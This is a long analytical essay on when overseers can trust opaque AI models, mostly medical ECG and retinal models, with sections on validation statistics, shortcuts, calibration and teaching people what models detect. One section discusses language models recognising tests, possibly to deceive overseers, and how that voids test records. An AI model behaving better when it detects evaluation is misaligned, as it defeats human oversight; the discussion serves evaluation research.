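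Durán is right to distrust the classifier, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with the definition of a reliable system as one whose outputs are true most of the time. If the network could identify criminals among new people, it would meet that definition even if it fitted criminology badly. The network more likely learned a shortcut, such as some difference in how the two sets of photographs were made, and would fail elsewhere. A poor fit with accepted knowledge is a good reason to suspect a shortcut and demand more testing. But it should not be enough to reject a system, because EchoNext would then have been rejected for not matching medical textbooks.

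Durán allows that if a system merely analyzes data, with no accepted theory built in, its outputs can still be justified once scientists have assessed them against what they know and tested them, for instance in clinical trials. EchoNext is also better connected to medicine than the face classifier is to criminology. Cardiologists defined the diseases it looks for, and an ultrasound can confirm them. But the step from the tracing to the disease doesn't fit accepted knowledge.

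### Validation or explanation

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) presents the same disagreement as one about when clinicians are justified in using a black-box system's output. The Validation View requires only that the system has passed the safety and reliability standards for drugs and medical devices. The Explanation View also requires that clinicians have an explanation that lets them understand why the system produced that output.

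Holm defends the Explanation View and first considers two objections to current explanations. A heat map can show which part of a lung scan influenced a model's output, but not what about that part mattered, so doctors tend to assume that the model detected whatever they would have looked for. Explanations produced after the fact may also differ from what led to the output. Holm replies that simplified accounts can still explain. For example, the ideal gas law omits much about real gases but still helps people understand them.

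Holm's main argument comes from shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. Suppose an opaque system ranks removing both breasts as the best option for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can describe the side effects and tell her that the system is very accurate, but can't explain why this operation is likely to work better than the other options. Holm thinks accuracy alone does not justify deferring to the system here, but accepts that it may be enough for decisions that don't call for this kind of deliberation.

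The argument is convincing for a mastectomy but weaker for an ultrasound, since a patient can weigh an hour of inconvenience against a 29% chance of disease without knowing what the model detected. Meeting Holm's requirement may also not give patients what they need. Under the invented hospital rule about soup and block capitals, a doctor can understand exactly why the rule produced a high score and still have nothing useful to tell the patient about why he is likely to fall ill again.

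### Is a flag like a lithium tablet?

Defenders of the Validation View often point out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019, and Chan (2023) sets it out in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades, and researchers still cannot explain its effect. If trials can justify prescribing lithium, they argue, good test results should be able to justify using an opaque model.

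Chan replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led to her decision. She knows that his moods are unstable, and she can look up the trial participants' ages and how many of them improved. With an opaque model, she may know the patient's age and the ages of the people in the training data, but not whether age affected the recommendation. Chan would allow such models mainly for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions the doctor can confirm independently. EchoNext is close to the second use, but the doctor has to order the scan before she can confirm anything.

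Every lithium tablet contains the same active substance, so a trial of some tablets is evidence about the rest. EchoNext is the same software each time, but its flags may depend on different features in different patients. A closer comparison would be a machine that picks one of fifty unlabeled pills for each patient. A trial could show that patients do better on the machine's pills than on a placebo, which would be a good reason to use the machine. But if one patient had a bad reaction, nobody could tell who else had taken the same pill.

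Because lithium is a single substance, doctors could learn a lot about it without knowing how it steadies mood. They can measure it in patients' blood, and they know that too much is poisonous. They also know that dehydration can raise the level, so they worry when a patient on lithium has been vomiting for two days. No one can track the feature behind an AI's flag from patient to patient in this way.

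London's argument therefore refutes the view that doctors must always know why something works. It doesn't show that a doctor can learn as much about the next patient from a model's record as from a drug trial. The two differ in degree, since a drug that helps most people can also fail in some for reasons nobody understands.

### High stakes and moral decisions

Some philosophers accept that opaque systems can be reliable but deny that this gives doctors knowledge. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) discuss a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system might malfunction without the doctor being able to tell, and a mistake could be disastrous. Schmidt and colleagues argue that even if the prediction is true, the doctor is right by luck, which is incompatible with knowledge. They rely on a version of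 the safety condition, which says roughly that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it.

*Luck and normative achievements* (Guindon, 2025) argues that knowledge does not require safety. Someone who accepts the safety condition could still ask why it would count against the model but not against an ordinary blood test, since doctors cannot see inside the laboratory's analyzer either. One answer is that laboratories regularly test their machines on samples with known values. A hospital could do the same with old tracings and would catch some software faults, but would not learn whether the model was wrong about today's patient. Peters points out that scientific conclusions drawn without AI also carry some risk of error.

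A doctor may not need knowledge. Most philosophers accept that a justified belief can be false, so a doctor who doesn't know that the cancer will return might still be justified in thinking it likely. The high stakes affect how likely a recurrence must be before she acts.

Smart and colleagues raise a different objection. They think reliability can justify believing a model's output but cannot morally justify decisions with serious consequences for people. Their example is COMPAS, which scores prisoners by how likely they are to reoffend. A prisoner cannot challenge the score or tell the model about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues argue that people must be able to contest such decisions and hold someone accountable for them, and they recommend adding human procedures around the model to make this possible.

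This is a reasonable demand, and a hospital or court could meet part of it without explaining the model. A judge can listen to the prisoner, depart from the score, and answer for the decision. But the prisoner still cannot challenge the grounds for the score. Smart and colleagues also object that a model's statistics about a group cannot explain why one member would reoffend. That is true of any statistical evidence, including the drug trials doctors rely on, so it isn't a reason to reject opaque models in particular. Whether a prisoner is owed more than a patient is a separate question about fairness.

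### Which record applies to this patient?

Reliabilists have to say which process produced a belief before they can say how reliable that process was. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman use the example of Smith, who looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near his house. The process could be described as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple tree in good light. Each has a different error rate, and picking one seems arbitrary. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

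For an overseer, this is a practical difficulty. Suppose the 255 flags in the screening example include one for a man of 45 whose tracing came from the emergency department. The hospital could describe the process that produced his flag in several ways:

| Type of flag | Flags | Ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 255 | 75 | 29% |
| Patient under 50 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Tracing from the emergency department | 90 | 36 | 40% |
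| Both | 12 | 4 | 33% |

If the hospital scans everyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, he gets a scan under three of these four descriptions. The last row fits him best, but it is based on only twelve people. If developers update the model, the whole table could describe an older version.

One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to James Beebe, is to keep dividing the cases until no further division would change the reliability. A doctor who knows what a conclusion is based on can often see which divisions to try. With unrecognized evidence, nobody may be able to make the most important division. Suppose the model raises 105 of its 255 flags because of one pattern, and 60 of those patients (57%) are ill. It raises the other 150 because of a second pattern, which indicated disease at the hospital where the model was trained. At this hospital, a brand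 of recorder produces that pattern, and only 15 of those patients (10%) are ill, the same rate as among patients in general. A flag is therefore strong evidence of disease only when the first pattern triggers it. The doctor can't tell which pattern triggered a flag, so she assigns all 255 patients a 29% chance of being ill.

Internalists have this problem too. Michael Bishop argues that it arises for any theory that lets people justify a belief by knowing that they used a reliable method, as the overseer does. Goldman replied that people can recognize that a process is reliable without describing it exactly. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, he can conclude that her technique is good even if he can't describe it. That seems right for shots like those he has watched, but he would need to know more about her technique to predict how she would do in a strong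 wind.

### Defeaters that nobody can see

A justified belief can lose its justification when the believer learns something new. Beddor gives the example of Dina, who sees a red sculpture in a gallery and believes that it is red. A staff member then tells her that the sculpture is white and lit by hidden red lights. Dina should stop believing that it is red, because she knows that she was relying on how it looked and that red light makes white things look red. If the staff member had instead told her that the floor had just been waxed, that would not have affected her belief.

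An overseer who doesn't know what evidence a model relied on cannot tell when that evidence is misleading. Suppose Truetemp comes in one spring day wearing a thick wool hat and says it is 70 degrees. It is really 58, but the hat has warmed the sensor on his scalp. His wife can see the hat but has no reason to think it matters, so she believes him, as she has done successfully all year.

The cardiologist is in the same position if a flagged patient has recently started a new medicine. She knows that many medicines alter an ECG, but not whether this one altered whatever the model responded to. She could discount the flag whenever something about the patient was unusual, but that is true of most patients, so she would reject many correct flags. She can still notice some reasons to doubt a flag, such as a loose electrode or a recent normal scan.

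Durán discusses a model for predicting the risk from pneumonia, which Caruana and colleagues found in 2015 rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate because hospitals had been giving those patients more intensive care. A doctor who relied on it to send an asthmatic patient home would have taken away the care that kept the patient's risk low. People noticed the problem because asthma has a name and doctors know that it is dangerous in someone with pneumonia. If a model had learned the same association from an unnamed pattern in a chest X-ray, its predictions would have been just as accurate on past patients, and doctors would have had no reason to object.

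Goldman's account of defeat gives an odd result here. It holds that a belief is defeated if the person had another reliable process available and using it would have led them to give up the belief. Truetemp's wife has no such process, since nothing she knows connects hats with his announcements, so her belief is undefeated. An internalist would probably agree that it is justified, because the hat gives her no reason for doubt. But the belief is false, and she would be better able to avoid the mistake if she knew about the sensor.

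She could discover the problem without finding the sensor by repeatedly checking him against a new thermometer and noting what was different whenever he was wrong. After enough cold mornings, she might notice that his errors depended on the hat. A hospital can study its model's mistakes the same way, but it will find only circumstances that someone has recorded and that recur often enough to stand out.

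## How much can testing establish?

A validation study estimates a model's error rates on cases like those tested. If a model flagged 75 of the 100 ill patients in a test, a hospital can expect it to flag about three quarters of its own ill patients, provided they are like the ones in the test. A larger test makes the figure more precise, but it doesn't make the test patients any more like the hospital's.

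### What a clean record shows

Precision is the easier part to calculate. Suppose a model sets the dose on a drug pump, and the overseer's main fear is that it will one day give ten times the right dose. It has set n doses without doing so. If the true rate of this failure is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A long clean record would be very unlikely if failures were common. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would give the record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

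n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean cases, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, she needs 30,000 clean cases. One failure among the first 3,000 would raise the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula for other levels of confidence. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the overseer needs about 4,600 clean cases for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

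Drug companies use the rule after a trial in which no case of a suspected side effect appeared. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. The rule also applies to subgroups, where the upper limit is much higher. If 60 of the 3,000 clean cases were endurance athletes, the upper limit for athletes is 3/60, or 1 in 20.

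A record can also be clean because nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, and for how long, before they take comfort from a count of zero. The cases also have to be independent, because three thousand doses for the same 30 patients provide little evidence about how the pump would treat anyone else.

The rule assumes that future cases come from the same population as the tested ones. For EchoNext, this assumption raises the generality problem, since nobody knows which differences between patients affect its results. The most direct way to make progress is to run the model somewhere else.

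### EchoNext-Mini at another hospital

*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, published in September 2026, reports such a test of EchoNext-Mini, a public model with the same design as EchoNext but trained on far less data, all from one New York medical center. Without retraining the model, the researchers ran it on one ECG from each of 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital who had a heart scan within a year after the ECG. The Boston patients were older than those in the New York data, and 69% of them were white, compared with 29% in New York.

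The researchers first ran the model on its own New York test set and got almost exactly the published results, so a mistake in running it is unlikely to explain what they found in Boston.

| Condition | AUROC in New York | AUROC in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| Thickened heart wall | 0.734 | 0.679 |
| Weak right pumping chamber | 0.866 | 0.837 |
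| Leaking mitral valve | 0.806 | 0.806 |

The overall result held up fairly well. With so many patients, the margin of error in Boston is tiny (0.786 to 0.794), but it covers only chance differences in which Boston patients were sampled. It doesn't account for how the result might differ at a third hospital, and the New York figure is well outside it.

The AUROC for aortic stenosis fell much further, and nobody knows why. Many scan reports did not grade the valve, so the researchers wondered whether they had counted some ill patients as healthy. When they kept only the patients with enough information to judge, the AUROC barely changed (0.782). If doctors had been listening for a murmur and had done worse in Boston, someone could have asked whether the wards were noisier, but there is no similar question to ask about a pattern that nobody has identified.

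The AUROC was 0.773 for patients under 65, 0.751 for those aged 65 to 79, and 0.732 for those 80 or over, all below the 0.790 for the full sample. This can happen because many pairs in the full sample match an ill 85-year-old with a healthy 50-year-old. The model could often rank such a pair correctly from age alone, so age probably accounts for some of its overall success.

### Correcting the probabilities

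AUROC measures only whether a model ranks patients in the right order. Halving all of the model's scores would leave it unchanged. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates, and EchoNext-Mini was poorly calibrated. Its average score for aortic stenosis in Boston was 0.404, but only 5.1% of the patients had the condition. It overestimated all eleven individual conditions, though its average score for structural heart disease as a whole was close to the true rate. For each of the eleven, its probabilities were less accurate than giving every patient the condition's average rate in Boston.

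The model had the same fault on its New York test set, so Boston was not the cause. The researchers found a clue in the model's final layer, which adds a constant to the score for each condition. If the scores were meant as real probabilities, the constant would reflect how common the condition was in the training data. All of EchoNext-Mini's constants are close to zero, which is the right value for a condition that half of patients have.

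The remedy, called a prior shift, puts the missing information back. It works with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. Take a patient with a score of 0.40 for a condition that 5% of the training patients had:

- The score corresponds to odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.667.
- The training prevalence corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526.
- Multiplying them gives odds of 0.035, which is a probability of about 0.03.

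A doctor who took the 0.40 at face value would think this patient was in serious danger, when his risk is a little below average. Across all the Boston patients, the correction cut the gap between the average predicted probability of aortic stenosis and its true rate from 35 percentage points to half a point. The correction requires only the training prevalences, which the developers had published, and no scans from the new hospital. It worked less well for fluid around the heart, where the Boston rate was far from the training rate, and a correction fitted to Boston's own scan results did better.

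So a hospital can repair a model's probabilities without knowing what the model detects, but this doesn't repair the ranking. The shift moves every patient's score for a condition in the same direction and leaves the order unchanged, so the loss on aortic stenosis remains. The ranking is still useful. If the Boston hospital could scan only a tenth of these patients, choosing those with the highest overall scores would find 19.1% of all the structural heart disease, compared with 10% for a random choice. Doctors don't choose at random, so the real gain would be smaller.

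### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

A model can also do well in a test because of a shortcut. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed how easily this happens by training neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays, which New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) numbers at 5,000, came from a large American study of arthritis whose participants had also answered questions about their diet. The networks made these predictions with surprising accuracy, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*.

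Eating refried beans presumably leaves no trace in the knees. But the X-rays came from several medical centers with different equipment, and *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that patients and their outcomes differed from center to center. A network that can identify where an X-ray was taken can therefore predict more about the patient. If 60% of patients at one center drink beer and 40% at another, recognizing the center is enough to be right 60% of the time. The researchers had little success removing such clues, because the networks picked up others. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

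People can reject the beans result on sight because they know that knees have little to do with beans. They can do the same when they recognize the feature a model used. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* gives the example of a text label added to an image. A radiologist who learned that a network was relying on the label would know at once that it had not found a disease.

Neither kind of knowledge helps much with unrecognized evidence. People cannot point to a misleading feature they have not identified. Implausibility is also a poor guide to whether a network used a shortcut, since cardiologists used to learn that an ECG could not reveal aortic stenosis, and radiologists did not expect an X-ray to reveal race. The beans result is less absurd than it sounds, because diet is related to body weight, which affects knees. The better reason to blame a shortcut is that the networks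 could detect the equipment, the center and the year.

Testing more patients at the same hospital does not expose a shortcut. Suppose a hospital uses one brand of ECG recorder on its heart ward and another everywhere else, and a model has learned only to tell the brands apart:

| Recorder | Ill | Healthy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A, heart ward | 300 | 700 | Flags everyone |
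| Brand B, other wards | 100 | 900 | Flags no one |

The model catches 75% of the ill patients. Of the patients it flags, 30% are ill, compared with 10% of those it doesn't flag. Testing another million patients from the same wards would give the same figures with a smaller margin of error.

To tell a shortcut from a real sign of disease, testers have to vary whatever might be causing the model's flags. They could record the same patients on both brands of recorder within an hour. The patients' hearts will hardly have changed, so if the flags change, the recorder is the cause. They could also test the model at a hospital whose heart ward uses brand B, or only on patients from the original heart ward. A model that relies on the brand would flag the wrong patients in the first test and every patient, ill or healthy, in the second. Gichoya and colleagues did something similar when they looked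 for the signal of race within one hospital and on one type of machine, and they still found it.

Few developers go this far. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reviews 33 studies of models that predict whether knee arthritis will get worse. Of these studies, 97% trained their models on the same collection of X-rays and scans that produced the beer and beans results, and only 27% tested them on data from elsewhere.

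Even a large external test may cover few places. The FDA's test of EchoNext included 102,219 patients, but they came from four health systems. If a shortcut fails, it is likely to fail for a whole hospital at once, so for this purpose the sample size is four. The rule of three is too rough for so small a sample, but the exact formula still works. If the model had succeeded in all four health systems, and the four were a random sample, the share of health systems where it fails could still be as high as 53%, because at that rate it would succeed in all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 health systems without a failure.

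Testers can also vary only the conditions they think of. If every hospital in the test records its sickest patients lying down and the others sitting up, a model that detects posture will pass at all of them. Hill thinks "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use models to discover new patterns in medicine. That seems right, and an implausible result that holds up across different hospitals, machines and kinds of patient has met much of that burden.

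### Accurate predictions and better health

A model can be accurate without helping patients. Doctors may ignore its flags, or there may be no treatment that works better when started early. To find out whether the model helps, researchers need to give the flags to some doctors but not others and compare what happens to their patients.

Several trials have done this with models that look for a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly divided 13,631 patients at a Taiwanese hospital into two groups. Doctors saw the model's alerts for only one group. Within 30 days, they had newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the other group. They ordered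 about the same number of scans in both. But the death rates were similar, at 4.3% in the alert group and 4.5% in the other, a difference well within the range of chance.

This is weak evidence that the alerts are useless. The gap of 0.4 percentage points amounts to about 27 extra diagnoses. Even if treatment had saved all 27 patients from dying within the month, the death rate would have fallen only from 4.5% to about 4.1%, and the trial was too small to distinguish that drop from chance. Treatment for a weak heart also usually takes longer than 30 days to improve survival.

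Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined this trial with one from the United States and one from Nigeria. Among 37,467 participants in all, AI screening raised new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The figure may be somewhat too high, because everyone in the Nigerian trial's AI group had a heart scan at the start whatever the model found. Ahmed and colleagues did not combine results on deaths, and they point out two ways in which more diagnoses could fail to help:

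- Overdiagnosis means finding disease that would never have harmed the patient.
- Lead-time bias makes early diagnosis look better than it is. If a man dies at 70, he survives for two years after a diagnosis at 68 and five years after a diagnosis at 65, although he lived no longer.

A comparison of death rates between randomized groups avoids both problems, since it counts everyone in each group, diagnosed or not.

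Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, conclude that trials of these models have shown earlier detection but no improvement in deaths, hospital admissions for heart failure, or the number of patients who start the recommended drugs. They advise against widespread use until results from larger trials are available. Pierre Elias, whose team built EchoNext, is a coauthor, so this caution comes partly from a developer of such models.

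There is at least one exception, a randomized trial of AI-read ECGs with deaths as its main outcome. It is included in a review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. After 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the group with AI alerts and 4.3% in the other group. Most of the benefit was among patients the model rated high-risk. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* notes that several of the trial's authors stood to profit from the system, which is a reason for another team to repeat the trial.

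Hospitals could also argue that a model benefits patients by showing that it finds a disease early and that early treatment helps. Abbaoui and colleagues cite a trial that supports the second claim for aortic stenosis. In that trial, EARLY-TAVR, patients without symptoms had fewer deaths, strokes and unplanned admissions for heart trouble combined if doctors treated them early instead of waiting. But doctors had found those patients in the usual ways. A model that uses unrecognized evidence may find patients with a milder or slower form of the disease, and nobody can tell whether it does by looking at the evidence.

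### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A scan can settle most questions about EchoNext within days. But a model that predicts which healthy people will have a stroke in the next ten years takes ten years to build a record. By then, doctors may have new treatments and the developers will probably have replaced the model several times.

Acting on a prediction can prevent the outcome that would have tested it. If a model predicts that a patient's cancer will return, and it does not return after she has chemotherapy, either the chemotherapy worked or the model was wrong. A trial that randomly left some patients untreated could settle this for patients in general, but few doctors would agree to that if they already trusted the model.

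In other cases, the outcome happened but nobody wrote it down. When a scan report had no entry for a condition, the EchoNext-Mini researchers counted the patient as healthy, as EchoNext's developers had done. The developers had asked doctors to check this rule against 50 patients' charts for each condition, and the doctors never found more than one mistake per condition. By the rule of three, even 50 charts without a mistake would be compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. Only 1.2% of the New York test cases had a leaking aortic valve, so the check could have missed errors that outnumbered the real cases of that condition.

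The entries were nearly always filled in in New York, but most Boston reports had no entry for a leaking aortic valve. The model's AUROC for this condition was 0.730 if the researchers counted the blanks as healthy and 0.634 if they left those patients out. They think the two figures are biased in opposite directions, so the true AUROC is probably somewhere between them. At the higher figure the model would be fairly useful, and at the lower one it would be not much better than chance.

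### Questions without an independent answer

Testers who have no independent way to establish the right answer often test a model against a substitute. The review of knee models found that models predicting surgery scored best, with a typical AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for models predicting visible joint damage. But whether someone has surgery also depends on whether they can get it. A model could do well on this test by detecting signs of wealth in an X-ray, and a hospital that treated its predictions as a measure of disease would send the wrong patients to the surgeon.

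When the correct answers aren't known, testers most often use expert opinion instead, which works especially badly when a model relies on evidence that experts don't recognize. Suppose experts answer a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a model does so 95% of the time, with independent errors. If the testers treat the experts' answers as correct, the model will appear to be right only 86% of the time. A perfect model would score 90%, while one that copied the experts, mistakes included, would score 100%. A model therefore loses points whenever it gets a question right by noticing something the experts missed.

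This limits a proposal by two legal scholars, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025). In *Beyond Explainability*, they argue that regulators should rely more on validation where explanation is impractical, as it can be in medicine, finance and criminal justice. They would require independent bodies to test systems before and after they go into use. The proposal suits a lender, who will eventually know which borrowers repaid. It is harder to apply to a court that asks a model which sentence would be fair, because no later event shows whether the answer was right. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also want validation to cover fairness and legal compliance, but testers would mostly have to check these by comparing the model with people's judgments. They leave open how far anyone can assess validity, particularly in systems that change over time.

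### Models that recognize a test

All of these tests assume that a model handles a test case as it would a real one. The assumption is safe for EchoNext, which receives a tracing and a few numbers and should process old tracings the same way as new ones. It is less safe for language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. AI companies publish safety reports called system cards with their new models, and several from 2026 describe models that showed signs of recognizing they were in a test.

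A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it, either because it plans to deceive the overseer or because its training rewarded good behavior in similar situations. In both cases, its test record is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure, and the overseer concludes that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognized 2,700 of the tasks as tests and behaved better because of it, only the other 300 are informative about real use, and the overseer can conclude only that the failure rate there is below 1 in 100. If it recognized all 3,000, the tests set no limit on that rate. The overseer usually can't tell how many tests the model recognized, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

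Testers try to make their tests realistic, but they can judge realism only by the features they notice. The knee X-ray networks could identify the year of an image that looked like any other to a doctor. A language model might distinguish an invented company's emails from a real one's by subtle features, such as how often people make typing mistakes or leave a message unanswered.

Testers can reduce the problem by replaying tasks from real use, so that the tests contain the same details. They can also check a random sample of the model's work after release, which removes the difference between tests and real use. Such sampling is a good way to learn how often a model makes ordinary mistakes. But when a failure would be unacceptable even once, such as a tenfold overdose, the overseer needs evidence before release, when only test results are available.

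## Can the model's evidence be translated into terms people recognize?

Overseers would depend less on test results if they could find out what a model had detected and judge that evidence for themselves. Researchers have managed this, at least partly, with photographs of the eye.

### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light, to look for disease. The photographs show its blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (a small pit that provides sharp central vision). Doctors did not know that the photographs also revealed a patient's sex until 2018, when Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network that could identify it with an AUROC of 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a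 network that reached 0.93, built with software that doctors can use without writing code. The network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from the research project that supplied its training data, but in only 78.6% of those from a specialist eye hospital, and in 69.4% of the hospital's photographs where disease affected the fovea. Korot and colleagues suspected that doctors might never learn which features such networks use.

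In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's evidence can be translated into terms people recognize. They first trained their own network to tell a person's sex from photographs of the eye. They used only healthy eyes, because some diseases are more common in one sex and the network might have learned to recognize those diseases instead. It reached an AUROC of 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another.

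Delavari and colleagues next made heat maps of the parts of each photograph that most affected the network's output, and used software that gradually altered a photograph to make the output more strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. They used these pictures to form hypotheses, rather than as explanations, and came up with 14 measurable ways in which men's and women's eyes might differ.

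They then measured all 14 on 100 photographs not used to train the network, and nine showed a significant difference. They measured those nine on another 400 photographs, and five showed it again. Men's retinal vessels had more branches and junctions and a greater total length, and they covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

The last round was essential. Men's optic discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations in the 100 photographs, a big difference, but by only 0.12 in the 400, which could easily have been chance. Even the five verified differences are small. Men's eyes averaged 349 junctions and women's 333, but the number varied a lot within each sex, so someone who always guessed that the eye with more junctions was the man's would be right only about 58% of the time.

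Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 eye doctors. Before the lesson, the doctors looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and picked the man's 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After a lesson of about 15 minutes, made up of a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they were right 65.9% of the time. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did just as well (66.2%), much as beginners could sort chicks once shown what to look for.

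### How much stayed untranslated

Because an AUROC is also a success rate on pairs, the doctors' scores are directly comparable with the networks' scores:

| Who or what judged the photographs | AUROC or its equivalent |
|---|---|
| Eye doctors before the lesson | 0.52 |
| Eye doctors after the lesson | 0.66 |
| Delavari and colleagues' network | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 0.93 |
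| Poplin and colleagues' network | 0.97 |

Delavari and colleagues say the doctors did about as well as the network, which fits the idea that people had learned everything the network used. This is weak evidence, since two students can both score 66% on a quiz by knowing different answers. The team also checked the five differences against the patients' sex, not the network's output, so the network may not use some of them. The doctors learned something true about eyes, but it may not be what the network detected.

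Some of the signal was also lost before the lesson began, because the team chose to interpret a simpler network whose visualizations were easier to understand. An earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), reports that a more complex network scored 0.68 and 0.79 on the same test photographs. The doctors' improvement over guessing was about a third of that achieved by Poplin's network (0.16 compared with 0.47), though the two studies used different photographs. Ipek Oruç, who led the research, thinks there are more differences to discover, according to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute.

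Measuring more features seems to recover more of the signal. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that estimates sex from 42 measurements of a photograph, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc, and the amounts of red, green and blue in nine places. The team tested the formula on 1,653 residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima and reports an accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 97% for AI. The 97% is actually Poplin's AUROC of 0.97, and the 80.4% is probably an AUROC too, since the team says it measured accuracy that way. If so, the formula gets almost two thirds of the way from guessing to Poplin's network, using only features that people can name.

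But no doctor could apply the formula by eye. She would have to notice that a patch beside the optic disc was slightly greener than usual, give that the right weight, and do the same for 41 other measurements. Delavari and colleagues point out that Yamashita's team chose its measurements based on what doctors already knew about eyes, so it is unclear whether any network uses them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

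Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns associated with plans, or deliberate sequences of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI system could learn to use it. Then they picked positions that illustrated each pattern and showed them, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four of the world's top grandmasters.

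In one of these positions, most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept its advantage. After studying such examples, all four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves than they had before. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that no human has, but that people can learn it.

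That is fair for the ideas the researchers taught. But they had already discarded every idea that another AI system couldn't learn, so the result is only weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. They also compared the grandmasters only with their own earlier scores, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Schut and colleagues didn't have to put the ideas into words because the grandmasters could generalize from examples. Cardiologists might learn from flagged tracings in the same way, if people can see the pattern. But a grandmaster puzzled by a move can play through the possible replies until she sees why it works, while a cardiologist puzzled by a flag can use a scan only to confirm that it was right, not to learn why.

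### Imitative generalization

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed a more general way for people to acquire a model's knowledge. *Imitative Generalisation* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version. The obvious alternative, training a model to answer questions about what it knows, could fail because people can only train it on questions whose answers they can check. The model might learn to give the answers people would give, even when it has better information.

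Imitative generalization looks for instructions that would let people make the predictions themselves:

1. Collect examples, each with an input x (such as a photograph) and a correct label y.
2. Search for the instructions, z, with the highest total of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).
3. Give those instructions to people and have them label a sample of new cases.
4. Train a model to imitate these people, and use it to label the remaining new cases.

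P(z) is the human prior, or how plausible people find the instructions before they see the examples. P(y | x, z) is the probability people would give to the correct label if they assumed the instructions were true, and the sum adds its logarithm over all the examples. People couldn't score millions of possible instructions by hand, so Barnes would train models to imitate their scores too. Every model in the scheme imitates people on the same kind of case it saw in training, while people extend what the examples teach to new kinds of cases.

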